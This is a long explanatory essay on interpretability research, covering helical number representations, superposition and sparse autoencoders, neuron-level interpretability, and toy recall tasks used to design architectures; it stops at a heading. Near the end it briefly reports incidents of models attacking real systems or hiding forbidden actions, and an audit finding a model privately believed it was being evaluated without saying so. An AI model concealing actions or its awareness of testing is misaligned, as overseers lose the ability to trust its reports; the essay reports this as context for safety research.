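Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

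They first examined how GPT-J stores single numbers, and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers and a component that grows steadily with the number. They added a period of 100, both because it also showed up strongly and because people write numbers in base 10. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, the shape of a corkscrew, so they described each number as a point on a helix with several periods. For 37, the period of 10 gives the last digit, 7, the period of 2 shows that the number is odd, and the steady component gives its rough size.

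To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave the model a sum, replaced its activity for the first number with the helix for a different number, and measured how far its output moved toward the answer to the new sum. At the best layer, the helix had 86% of the effect of copying in the real activity for the new number. A general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions had 74%, and a polynomial had 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. This is good evidence that these models use periodic representations to add.

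They then proposed that the models rotate the two numbers' helices to produce a helix for the answer, as in the Clock. In GPT-J, a small group of attention heads brings the numbers to the final position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the model's activity better than a general 27-dimensional summary.

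Two other studies describe addition differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, argues that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb carried out by individual units, instead of one algorithm. It labels one unit, for example, as responding to results between 4 and 6, and that unit raises the probability of outputs such as "5" and "05". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced computations inside Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A blog review of the paper reports that the model adds with learned heuristics and features that act like entries in a lookup table. One such feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5.

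Some of this disagreement is about how to describe the same behavior. A unit that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a wave with a period of 10, so one researcher could call it a heuristic and another part of a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit helices to the activity of individual units in GPT-J. But a feature that responds only to the pair 6 and 9 is harder to reconcile with rotation, because rotation handles every pair of digits by the same procedure, while a lookup table needs an entry for each pair. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also add differently from GPT-J.

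Wrong answers could help decide between the accounts. If a model rotates a helix imprecisely, its errors should follow the helix's periods, for instance by landing on a neighbouring last digit or missing by exactly 10. If it relies on separate rules, errors should cluster on the sums that few rules cover. In their replacement experiments, Kantamneni and Tegmark used only sums the model had answered correctly, to reduce noise, and so left out nearly a fifth of GPT-J's answers.

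### Did the toy bias the search?

Of the toy tasks considered so far, modular addition makes the best case for studying small networks. Nanda and colleagues gave later researchers a specific idea of what to look for, and periodic representations of numbers did turn up in language models with tens of thousands of times as many parameters. Researchers could not have predicted the particular periods from the small network, though, because it used five apparently arbitrary frequencies, while the language models use periods that suit decimal numbers.

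The same success could make researchers too quick to see waves in other networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that modular addition appeals to analysts because waves describe it simply, and that analysts look inside networks for variables resembling the parts of that description. This can narrow the evidence, as it did when Zhong and colleagues chose to concentrate on circular networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark guarded against the problem by comparing the helix with general summaries that assume no particular shape. The helix compared unfavorably on three of five other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5. They acknowledged that numbers may have further structure that the helix misses.

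Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for the Clock is weaker than their evidence for the helix. They treat a helix for the sum as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock, but the Pizza method also produces waves that depend on the sum, and a large enough lookup table could too. Finding the helix therefore does not show how the model calculated the sum. They took this step of their explanation from the 2023 analysis of the small network, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues now say the small network does not carry it out.

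## Superposition: from a toy model to tools for large models

The rotation method gave researchers something specific to look for when language models add. Superposition is a broader idea about how networks store any kind of information, and it has guided the design of tools for very large models. It started as a possible answer to a puzzle about single units.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

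Some units in trained networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image, while others, called polysemantic units, respond to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic units make networks harder to reverse engineer, because a researcher can't tell from a unit's activity alone which of these things is in the input.

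In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one explanation for polysemantic units. They assumed that a network represents each feature, or property of the input, as a direction in the space of its activity. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store more features than this space has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. A layer that uses these directions can store far more features than it has units, with some interference between them. Some units must then help represent several features, which makes them polysemantic.

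Polysemantic units can have causes other than lack of space. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work showing that they can arise by accident, from noise or from training that encourages sparse activity.

Researchers could not easily test the superposition hypothesis on a language model, because nobody has a list of the model's features. Features are also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues mostly meant properties that any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit to, and they admitted that this definition is slightly circular. They made up the features for their toy model themselves.

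### Five features in two dimensions

Each input to the toy model is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. This simulates features that are usually absent, as most passages of text don't mention Martin Luther King. The network squeezes the n numbers into a smaller number, m, and then tries to restore the original list:

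h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights, and each of its columns gives one feature's direction in the m-dimensional space. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so each output measures how far h points along one feature's direction. The list b holds the biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance I:

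L = Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> I<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>)²

With five features, two dimensions and high sparsity, training arranges the directions as a pentagon, 72° apart. If every direction has length 1, two features interfere by the cosine of the angle between them. This is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features further apart. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1:

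| Feature | Before the bias | After a bias of −0.31 | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −1.12 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative interference without changing the active feature. The bias removes the positive interference, but it also lowers the active feature from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can partly make up for this. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a fully active feature comes out at 1, but a half-active one comes out at only 0.28.

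Without ReLU, storing an extra feature is never worth the interference it causes. Elhage and colleagues found that a linear version of the network always stored the m most important features and ignored the rest.

### Why rare features can share space

The pentagon fails when features that are not neighbours are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, they largely cancel out. Their outputs are 0, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, has an output of 0.31. Two neighbouring features can be active together without error. If features 1 and 2 are both fully active, their outputs are both exactly 1.

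The next table gives the average error for each number of active features, assuming that active features always have the value 1 and that all five features are equally important.

| Active features | Average squared error | Chance if each is active 10% of the time | Chance if each is active 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.86 | 0.8% | 31% |
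| 4 | 2.50 | 0.05% | 16% |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.001% | 3% |

The pentagon's error, weighted by these chances, is 0.12 when each feature is active 10% of the time and 1.47 when each is active 50% of the time. A network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output the average value for the other three. Its error would be 0.27 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so sharing dimensions gives a lower error only when features are rare enough.

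The trained networks followed this pattern. When all five features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues studied the change from one arrangement to another with two features and one dimension. If the features point in opposite directions, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The network reproduces either feature exactly when it is active alone, but the two cancel out when they are equally active. Suppose there are no biases and each feature is independently active a share p of the time, always with the value 1. Ignoring one feature gives an average error of p. Sharing the dimension gives an error of 2 whenever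 both features are active, or 2p² on average, so sharing is better if p is below a half. If the second feature is only a quarter as important as the first, sharing is better only if p is below 0.2.

When p crosses the threshold, the best weights jump directly from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues calculated where such jumps should occur, then trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The trained networks also changed abruptly, which the researchers compared to a phase change in physics.

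Larger versions of the toy model, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, arranged their features in small regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. Elhage and colleagues thought this looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly a peculiarity of the toy model. They had firmly established that a network can store and recover more features than it has dimensions, but they said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. In a passage quoted in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, they wrote that the best validation of a toy model is whether its predictions are consistent with observations.

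### From the hypothesis to a tool

If the hypothesis is right, the activity of a layer at any moment is the sum of a few feature directions out of a very large number. A researcher might then be able to recover the directions from recorded activity alone. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity a of the first:

f = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = Df + d

The list f is usually much longer than a. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise

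‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f<sub>i</sub>

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activity. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of f to 0. Some designs instead limit the number of active entries. After training, each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate the corresponding entry of f.

The pentagon shows why this could work. When features are rare, most of the network's non-zero activity lies along five lines running out from the centre. A sparse autoencoder with five entries can reproduce any point on these lines with one active entry, but only if its directions match the lines. A method that looked for two directions at right angles would miss them.

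The toy model made sparse autoencoders look promising because its data suited them perfectly. Its features were sparse directions that occurred independently of one another. Features in real models may be related, and a sparse autoencoder can then fail to recover them. Suppose a language model has one feature for animals and another for dogs. Every text about dogs activates both, so the sparsity penalty favours one entry for "dog and animal" and another for "animal, but not a dog". The sparse autoencoder can then reproduce the activity perfectly using one entry at a time, but neither entry matches the animal feature.

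Researchers have also used the toy model to test methods, because the correct answer is known, much as others use compiled networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, tests a method for splitting up a network's weights, rather than its activity, by checking whether it recovers the separate columns of the toy model's weight matrix.

### Features found in language models

Sparse autoencoders find recognisable features in large models. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that it had extracted them from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in commercial use. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge, and others associated with deception and bioweapons. When Anthropic added the bridge feature to the model's activity at every word, the model mentioned the bridge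 whatever the user asked.

The bridge experiment is good evidence that the direction influences what the model writes about, but it doesn't show that the model builds its activity from this particular set of features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a sparse autoencoder gives a sparse description that reproduces the activity, and that other descriptions might reproduce it equally well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model reported different results. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

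The copies also leave out a lot. In an online comment from 2024, Lucius Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activity with a sparse autoencoder's copy usually made a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside interpretability research didn't realise this, perhaps partly because almost all papers on sparse autoencoders report the loss on an ordinary scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is a much greater setback. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that converting losses into computing power is difficult.

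### Comparisons with simpler methods

In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared classifiers built on the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activity trained on labelled examples. The probe did better, especially on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

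AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, covered steering, which means changing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning often worked better than interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders.

Both tests used concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. A probe can learn directly from labelled examples of harmful prompts, while a sparse autoencoder has to find the concept without labels. Sparse autoencoders were promising mainly because they might reveal features nobody had thought to look for, and these comparisons hardly test that. They do show that a recognisable feature may be poor at detecting the concept it is named after.

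### Random networks and simulated features

Researchers often score a feature by having a language model describe it and checking whether the description predicts when the feature is active on new text. Joshi and colleagues note that these scores can be high even on random structure. For instance, different words still produce different activity in a transformer with random weights, so a feature that responds to one rare word can get an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing. A high score may reflect the structure of the text, so researchers need to compare trained networks with random ones before they attribute a feature to training.

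Simulated data allow a more direct test, since researchers know the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that benchmarks on language models are too noisy to separate good designs from bad ones, and that earlier simulations were too small and unrealistic. Their simulated features are correlated and form hierarchies, as when "dog" falls under "animal". They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model.

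Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoders, which pick features one at a time to account for the remaining activity, copied the activity more accurately by exploiting the noise from superposition, but they didn't learn the true features. More accurate copying therefore doesn't guarantee better features, even though these networks are trained partly to copy accurately.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test the benchmarks. It simulates 16,384 features, four times the number of entries in each sparse autoencoder. It includes 35 trained sparse autoencoders of five designs, as well as some with random weights, one with shuffled directions and one that gives the exact activity of the first 4,096 features. On a sound benchmark, the last of these should score well above the ones with random weights.

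Like the networks compiled from programs, these simulations share an assumption with the tools they test, in this case that features are directions.

### Superposition in real networks

Sparse autoencoders could recover a language model's features badly even if the model stores them exactly as the toy model does, so none of these failures refutes superposition. To test the toy model's prediction, researchers have to look for superposition in real networks.

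In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used the toy model to explain scaling laws, the regular curves that describe how language models improve as they grow. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay. When superposition was weak, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies of the features did too. When it was strong, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, for many different patterns of frequency. This is because two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the dimensions halves the interference.

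They then examined several families of open language models, treating each token as a feature. A model typically has many more tokens than dimensions to represent them, so some overlap is unavoidable. As width increased, the overlaps and losses both fell about as the toy model predicted. Other theories can also produce power laws, so the loss curve alone would be weak evidence, but the overlaps were measured directly. This is one of the better examples of researchers testing a toy model's prediction on real models.

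In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* used evidence about single units to argue that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network that had made polysemantic units famous. Cammarata had helped propose superposition after he and Chris Olah found the original example, a car feature spread across dog units, in 2019. He now thinks InceptionV1's cat and car unit detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's report on the essay, the unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

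Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with changes to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In smaller versions, units covered broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. The toy model's basic setup could not have produced these broader units because its features occur independently. A network that runs short of space therefore has no similar features to group together and can only ignore some features or let unrelated ones share space.

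Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's activity. About 7% have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 units in GPT-2 XL, whereas in his 2023 project he could interpret only 1.7% of all the units. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called the essay a solid contribution but warned that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

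The estimates depend on what counts as one job. Nanda thought the essay's definition was too loose and told readers that the essay shouldn't significantly change their overall view. The concern is reasonable, since a determined observer can find a common theme in almost any set of pictures. A good description should also predict what the unit does in new cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions this way in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, and concluded that units are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

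*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what units contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One unit in a Llama model activates for two inputs with little in common, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

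An explanation can be long even when each unit in it is readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units each of 23 open models had to keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

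The results on units and on scaling are compatible because they concern different parts of a transformer. Cammarata and the others studied units in feedforward layers, where each unit has its own activation function. The toy model compresses its features into h, which has no activation function, so no coordinate of h is special. The same is true of the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer, where Liu, Liu and Gore measured overlaps. A transformer could have readable units and still store more features in that list than the list has dimensions. If Cammarata is right, the toy model describes something that happens in language models but is the wrong explanation for the puzzle that prompted it.

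### Choosing problems by their use

The largest interpretability teams have meanwhile changed how they choose what to study. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team would start from problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those where interpretability has a comparative advantage, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are stand-ins for safety problems that can be tested on current models. Nanda's first example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic started that work with a practical problem, whereas the researchers who built sparse autoencoders started with a theory of how networks store features.

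Proxy tasks make it harder to count an explanation as a success just because it is complete and elegant, since a simpler method may do better on the same task. Orgad and colleagues similarly recommend comparing every method with prompting and fine-tuning, and using large models and real data. But success on a proxy may not carry over to the real task, and researchers may favour problems that are easy to measure, as they once favoured networks that were easy to analyse. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the causal assumptions under which success on a proxy should carry over.

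Anthropic's team followed a year later. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what matters. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult. None of these reasons is evidence against superposition.

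Some of Anthropic's newer tools don't look for sparse directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, which, as with sparse autoencoders, doesn't guarantee a true explanation, so the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

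## Recall tasks: when toy problems choose the architecture

While interpretability researchers use toy tasks to explain existing networks, architecture designers use them to decide which networks to build. A misleading task can therefore lead a team to spend its training budget on the wrong design.

### Why designers look beyond attention

Attention compares every position in a text with every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about a million pairs of positions, and one of 100,000 tokens has ten billion. While generating text, a transformer also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

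Many alternatives to standard attention compress everything read so far into a memory of fixed size. In the simplest form of linear attention, the memory is the sum of each token's key multiplied by its value. Suppose the keys are A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), with values 4 and 3. The memory becomes 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.8, 2.4). Looking up A gives (1, 0) · (5.8, 2.4) = 5.8 instead of 4, because the two keys overlap.

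Some newer designs reduce this error with the delta rule. Before storing B, the network looks it up and gets 2.4, so it adds only the missing 0.6, multiplied by B's key. The memory becomes (4.36, 0.48).

| Key | Right value | Plain addition | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5.8 | 4.36 |
| B | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |

The correction is a gradient descent step on the memory's error, much like the one proposed for in-context regression. It doesn't remove all interference, and when there are more keys than the memory has dimensions, keys have to overlap, like features in superposition.

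Comparing such designs at full scale is too expensive for most groups. According to Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025), academic researchers typically train models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, while some complex skills appear only at around 7 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the larger run needs over 500 times as much, and a fair comparison requires a run that size for each design. Toy tasks let designers try many ideas quickly, which *Retrievit* (2026) gives as a main reason for using them.

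### Looking up a key

The most popular of these tasks is associative recall. The network reads a list of key-value pairs, then a key, and must give the matching value. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 B", the answer is 3. Predicting ordinary text often requires similar recall. If a story has introduced somebody as Tim Rice, a model that reads "Tim" again should predict "Rice".

A transformer usually needs two attention layers for this. The first copies each token to the next position, so the position holding 3 also records that B came before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the position marked with B and copies the 3.

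A network with a fixed memory has to store the pairs before it knows which one it will need. With n pairs and V possible values, this takes at least n log₂ V bits, as *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) explains. For 1,000 pairs and 8,192 possible values, that is 13,000 bits.

### H3, designed to pass the test

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues built an architecture, H3, around synthetic recall tasks. H3 is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that trains quickly because its memory changes by a linear rule. Earlier state-space models were poor at recall. H3 added one component that remembers the last few tokens and another that carries information across the whole text. It multiplied their outputs with other signals so that the network could compare tokens.

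H3 matched attention on the toy tasks. On real text, its perplexity was within 0.4 points of a transformer's. (A perplexity of 11 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.) A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point. The toy tasks had led to a nearly competitive design, but they didn't explain why a network that could do recall still benefited from attention.

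### Recall in real text

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, looked for the reason. Two of them had also worked on H3. They trained 17 language models of five types, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile, a large collection of text. They mainly compared attention with gated convolutions, a family that includes H3, Hyena and RWKV. A convolution combines earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back each token is, and gating multiplies the result by another signal.

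They separated out the tokens that seemed to require recall. A token counted if it completed a pair of consecutive tokens that had already occurred in the same text and was too rare in the training data for the model to have memorised. The table gives perplexities for models of similar size.

| Design | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
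| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |

Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for an average of 82% of the gap to attention. On the other tokens, Hyena and RWKV did slightly better than attention. On recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion, with a perplexity of 2.41 versus 3.43 (lower is better).

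H3 had passed a test of recall but was the worst of these three designs at recall on real text. Arora and colleagues traced this to the test, which had one query, always at the end, and fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text requires many look-ups at unpredictable places, with a large vocabulary. They therefore proposed multi-query associative recall, in which the network reads, for example, "A 4 B 3 C 6" and must then supply the values for C, A and B in turn.

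On this version, with 8,192 different tokens, two-layer attention networks solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens while storing 64 numbers per position. The gated convolutions reached 90% accuracy only if they stored at least as many numbers per position as the sequence had tokens. A convolution's weights are fixed after training, so how far back it looks can't depend on the key. Attention can look back ten places for one key and nine for the next because it finds each place by its content.

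Arora and colleagues also proved that gated convolutions can solve the task with a number of parameters roughly proportional to the length. This proof doesn't rule out smaller networks. The evidence that smaller networks can't solve the task comes mainly from the experiments, which show what training found rather than what such networks could compute.

The strongest part of the study is an intervention in which the researchers added attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution model with about 360 million parameters, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. The model's perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. Applying attention at random positions instead raised perplexity to 12.94, although it helped somewhat in a smaller model. The test could be partly circular, because the rule for placing attention is nearly the same as the rule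 for identifying recall tokens. But overall perplexity covers every token, so its improvement doesn't depend on how the researchers defined recall.

### Scores that predict larger runs

*Zoology* started from a failure on real text and changed the toy task to match it. Designers would rather have toy tasks that predict such failures before anyone trains a large model. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tried to provide such tasks in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. Their tests, called MAD, include several kinds of recall, selective copying, compression and memorisation.

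Under MAD, researchers train small networks on each task with a fixed amount of computation and rank the designs by their scores. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) describes the working hypothesis that these scores predict how a design improves as it grows. To test this, Poli and colleagues trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The toy scores correlated with the perplexity each design reached when its size and amount of training data were chosen to make the best use of a given amount of computation.

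This is the right kind of evidence for a claim that the tests are predictive, and it supports using them to discard weak designs. It is less helpful for choosing between two good designs, because a correlation can be strong overall even when the best designs are ranked in the wrong order. The designs were also built from the same set of parts, so a new kind of part could have a weakness that none of the tasks covers.

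Many researchers misread such a ranking on an older benchmark, Long Range Arena, introduced in 2020. Its six tasks have inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, including pictures presented one pixel at a time and nested operations on lists of digits. State-space models such as S4, a predecessor of H3, outscored transformers by a wide margin, which these researchers took as evidence that state-space models handled long inputs better.

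Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta (2023) found in *Never Train from Scratch* that much of the gap came from starting every network with random weights. They first trained each network to fill in hidden parts of the task's inputs, without using the answers or any outside data, and then trained it on the task. Ordinary transformers then matched S4's published results. The benchmark had mostly measured how well a design learns without pretraining, which matters little for language models because they are all pretrained.

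Most recall tests also train models from random weights. A program can generate unlimited examples, so training data doesn't run short, but a low score may still mean that a design learns the task slowly rather than that it can't do it. This objection applies less to *Zoology* because it also measured recall in models trained on ordinary text.

### Five tasks that need depth

Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, argues that comparisons on real text are unreliable at academic scale and that most toy tasks are too easy. To test the reliability of real-text comparisons, Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their data. Their scores on standard benchmarks often differed by 2 to 4 percentage points, and their scores on two tests of extracting facts from documents differed by 8 or 9. Published improvements at this scale are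 often about 2 points, so a new architecture may score higher by chance.

The second argument leads to a rule against shallow tasks, which explicitly excludes associative recall and copying. Small, shallow networks can solve them, so they can't show whether a design makes good use of many layers. Allen-Zhu also excluded written reasoning steps, because they would turn a task with many steps into a series of simple look-ups. The five tasks that met these conditions are:

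- **Depo** tests reasoning depth. The network reads a shuffled list of links such as A→C, C→D and D→B, and must say where a given number of hops leads. Three hops from A lead to B.
- **Brevo** tests breadth. The network reads a web of dependencies and must list everything that one item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order.
- **Capo** tests how many facts a network can store per parameter. It reads up to two million invented biographies, 100 times each.
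- **Mano** tests calculation with memorised facts. The network works out nested sums modulo 23 in a single step. For (4 × 6) + (3 − 9), the answer is 18.
- **Lano** tests grammar. The network learns to produce strings that follow an artificial set of nested rules, where no single symbol reveals which rule produced it.

Designs often scored very differently on these tasks, such as 90% against 5%. Allen-Zhu still trained each design at several sizes and levels of difficulty, because luck affected results on the hardest toy tasks too. All designs had the same training budget, so the results measure how fast a network learns a skill, not whether it could eventually learn it.

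### Canon layers

While working with these tasks, Allen-Zhu developed the Canon layer, a small addition that mixes each position with the three before it. If h<sub>t</sub> is the list of numbers at position t, the layer computes

h′<sub>t</sub> = h<sub>t</sub> + w₀h<sub>t</sub> + w₁h<sub>t−1</sub> + w₂h<sub>t−2</sub> + w₃h<sub>t−3</sub>

where training sets the weights w, with a separate weight for each number in the list. Designers can insert the layer at up to four points in each block of a network. It adds less than half a percent to the parameters of a small transformer, though in a simple implementation it slowed a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 12% to 21%.

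The layer passes information to the next token, as the first attention layer does in recall, but with little computation. In transformers, it increased reasoning depth on Depo by a factor of two to four, a larger gain than one would expect from saving about one layer. In gated linear attention (GLA), a simple design with a fixed memory, it raised the depth from one hop to four. With this change, GLA matched or outperformed Mamba2, a more elaborate state-space model.

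Mamba2 already contained a similar short convolution, derived from the component that H3 used to remember recent tokens. When Allen-Zhu removed this convolution, Mamba2's performance fell to the level of plain GLA. Much of Mamba2's advantage came from this small component rather than from the state-space mechanism it is known for.

The learning curves on Depo support the rule against shallow tasks. In some runs, transformers learned one-hop questions equally fast with and without Canon layers, and a difference appeared only at two hops or more, so a recall test would not have shown it. Allen-Zhu explains that networks learn one hop, then two, and so on, and that Canon layers help corrections from the harder questions reach the parts of the network that handle the earlier steps.

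Recall still mattered, though. With Canon layers, transformers managed 8 or 16 hops on the two versions of Depo, while the three designs with fixed memories managed only 4. The fixed-memory designs had trouble reaching 99% accuracy even on one or two hops, and such errors build up. If each look-up were right 90% of the time, four in a row would succeed 66% of the time and sixteen only 19%. Lack of space doesn't explain the gap, since storing the pairs in one version takes less than 1,700 bits and Mamba2's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers.

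### What reappeared in real pretraining

Allen-Zhu then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web text. Differences that survived the noise mostly agreed with the toy results:

| Toy result | Result on real text |
|---|---|
| Canon layers lift GLA to the level of Mamba2 or above | Reappeared |
| Mamba2 without its short convolution falls to GLA's level | Reappeared |
| Canon layers rescue transformers that have no position codes | Reappeared |
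| Fixed-memory designs are worse at retrieval | Reappeared, even in short texts |
| Canon layers at least double a standard transformer's reasoning depth | Did not reappear |
| Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule design, needs its short convolution for some tasks | Did not reappear |

The missing gain in reasoning depth is the most important failure, because it was the main result for transformers. Every model failed at two hops. Given the birth years of three people and three statements such as "X was born in the same year as Y", the models found the right year 30% to 36% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Standard transformers also got similar benchmark scores with and without Canon layers.

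Allen-Zhu attributes this to a shortage of multi-step reasoning examples in ordinary web text, and suggests that the toy tasks may predict how architectures will behave once training data improve. That may be true, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because whenever a toy result fails to reappear outside the toy task, one can blame the data. Testing the claim requires stating how much training should be enough for the result to reappear.

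Larger runs provide some support. In Allen-Zhu's preliminary results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, transformers with Canon layers clearly beat those without, and GLA with Canon layers matched Gated DeltaNet and beat Mamba2. Allen-Zhu proposed the layer, so replication by another group would strengthen these results.

### Models released in 2025 and 2026

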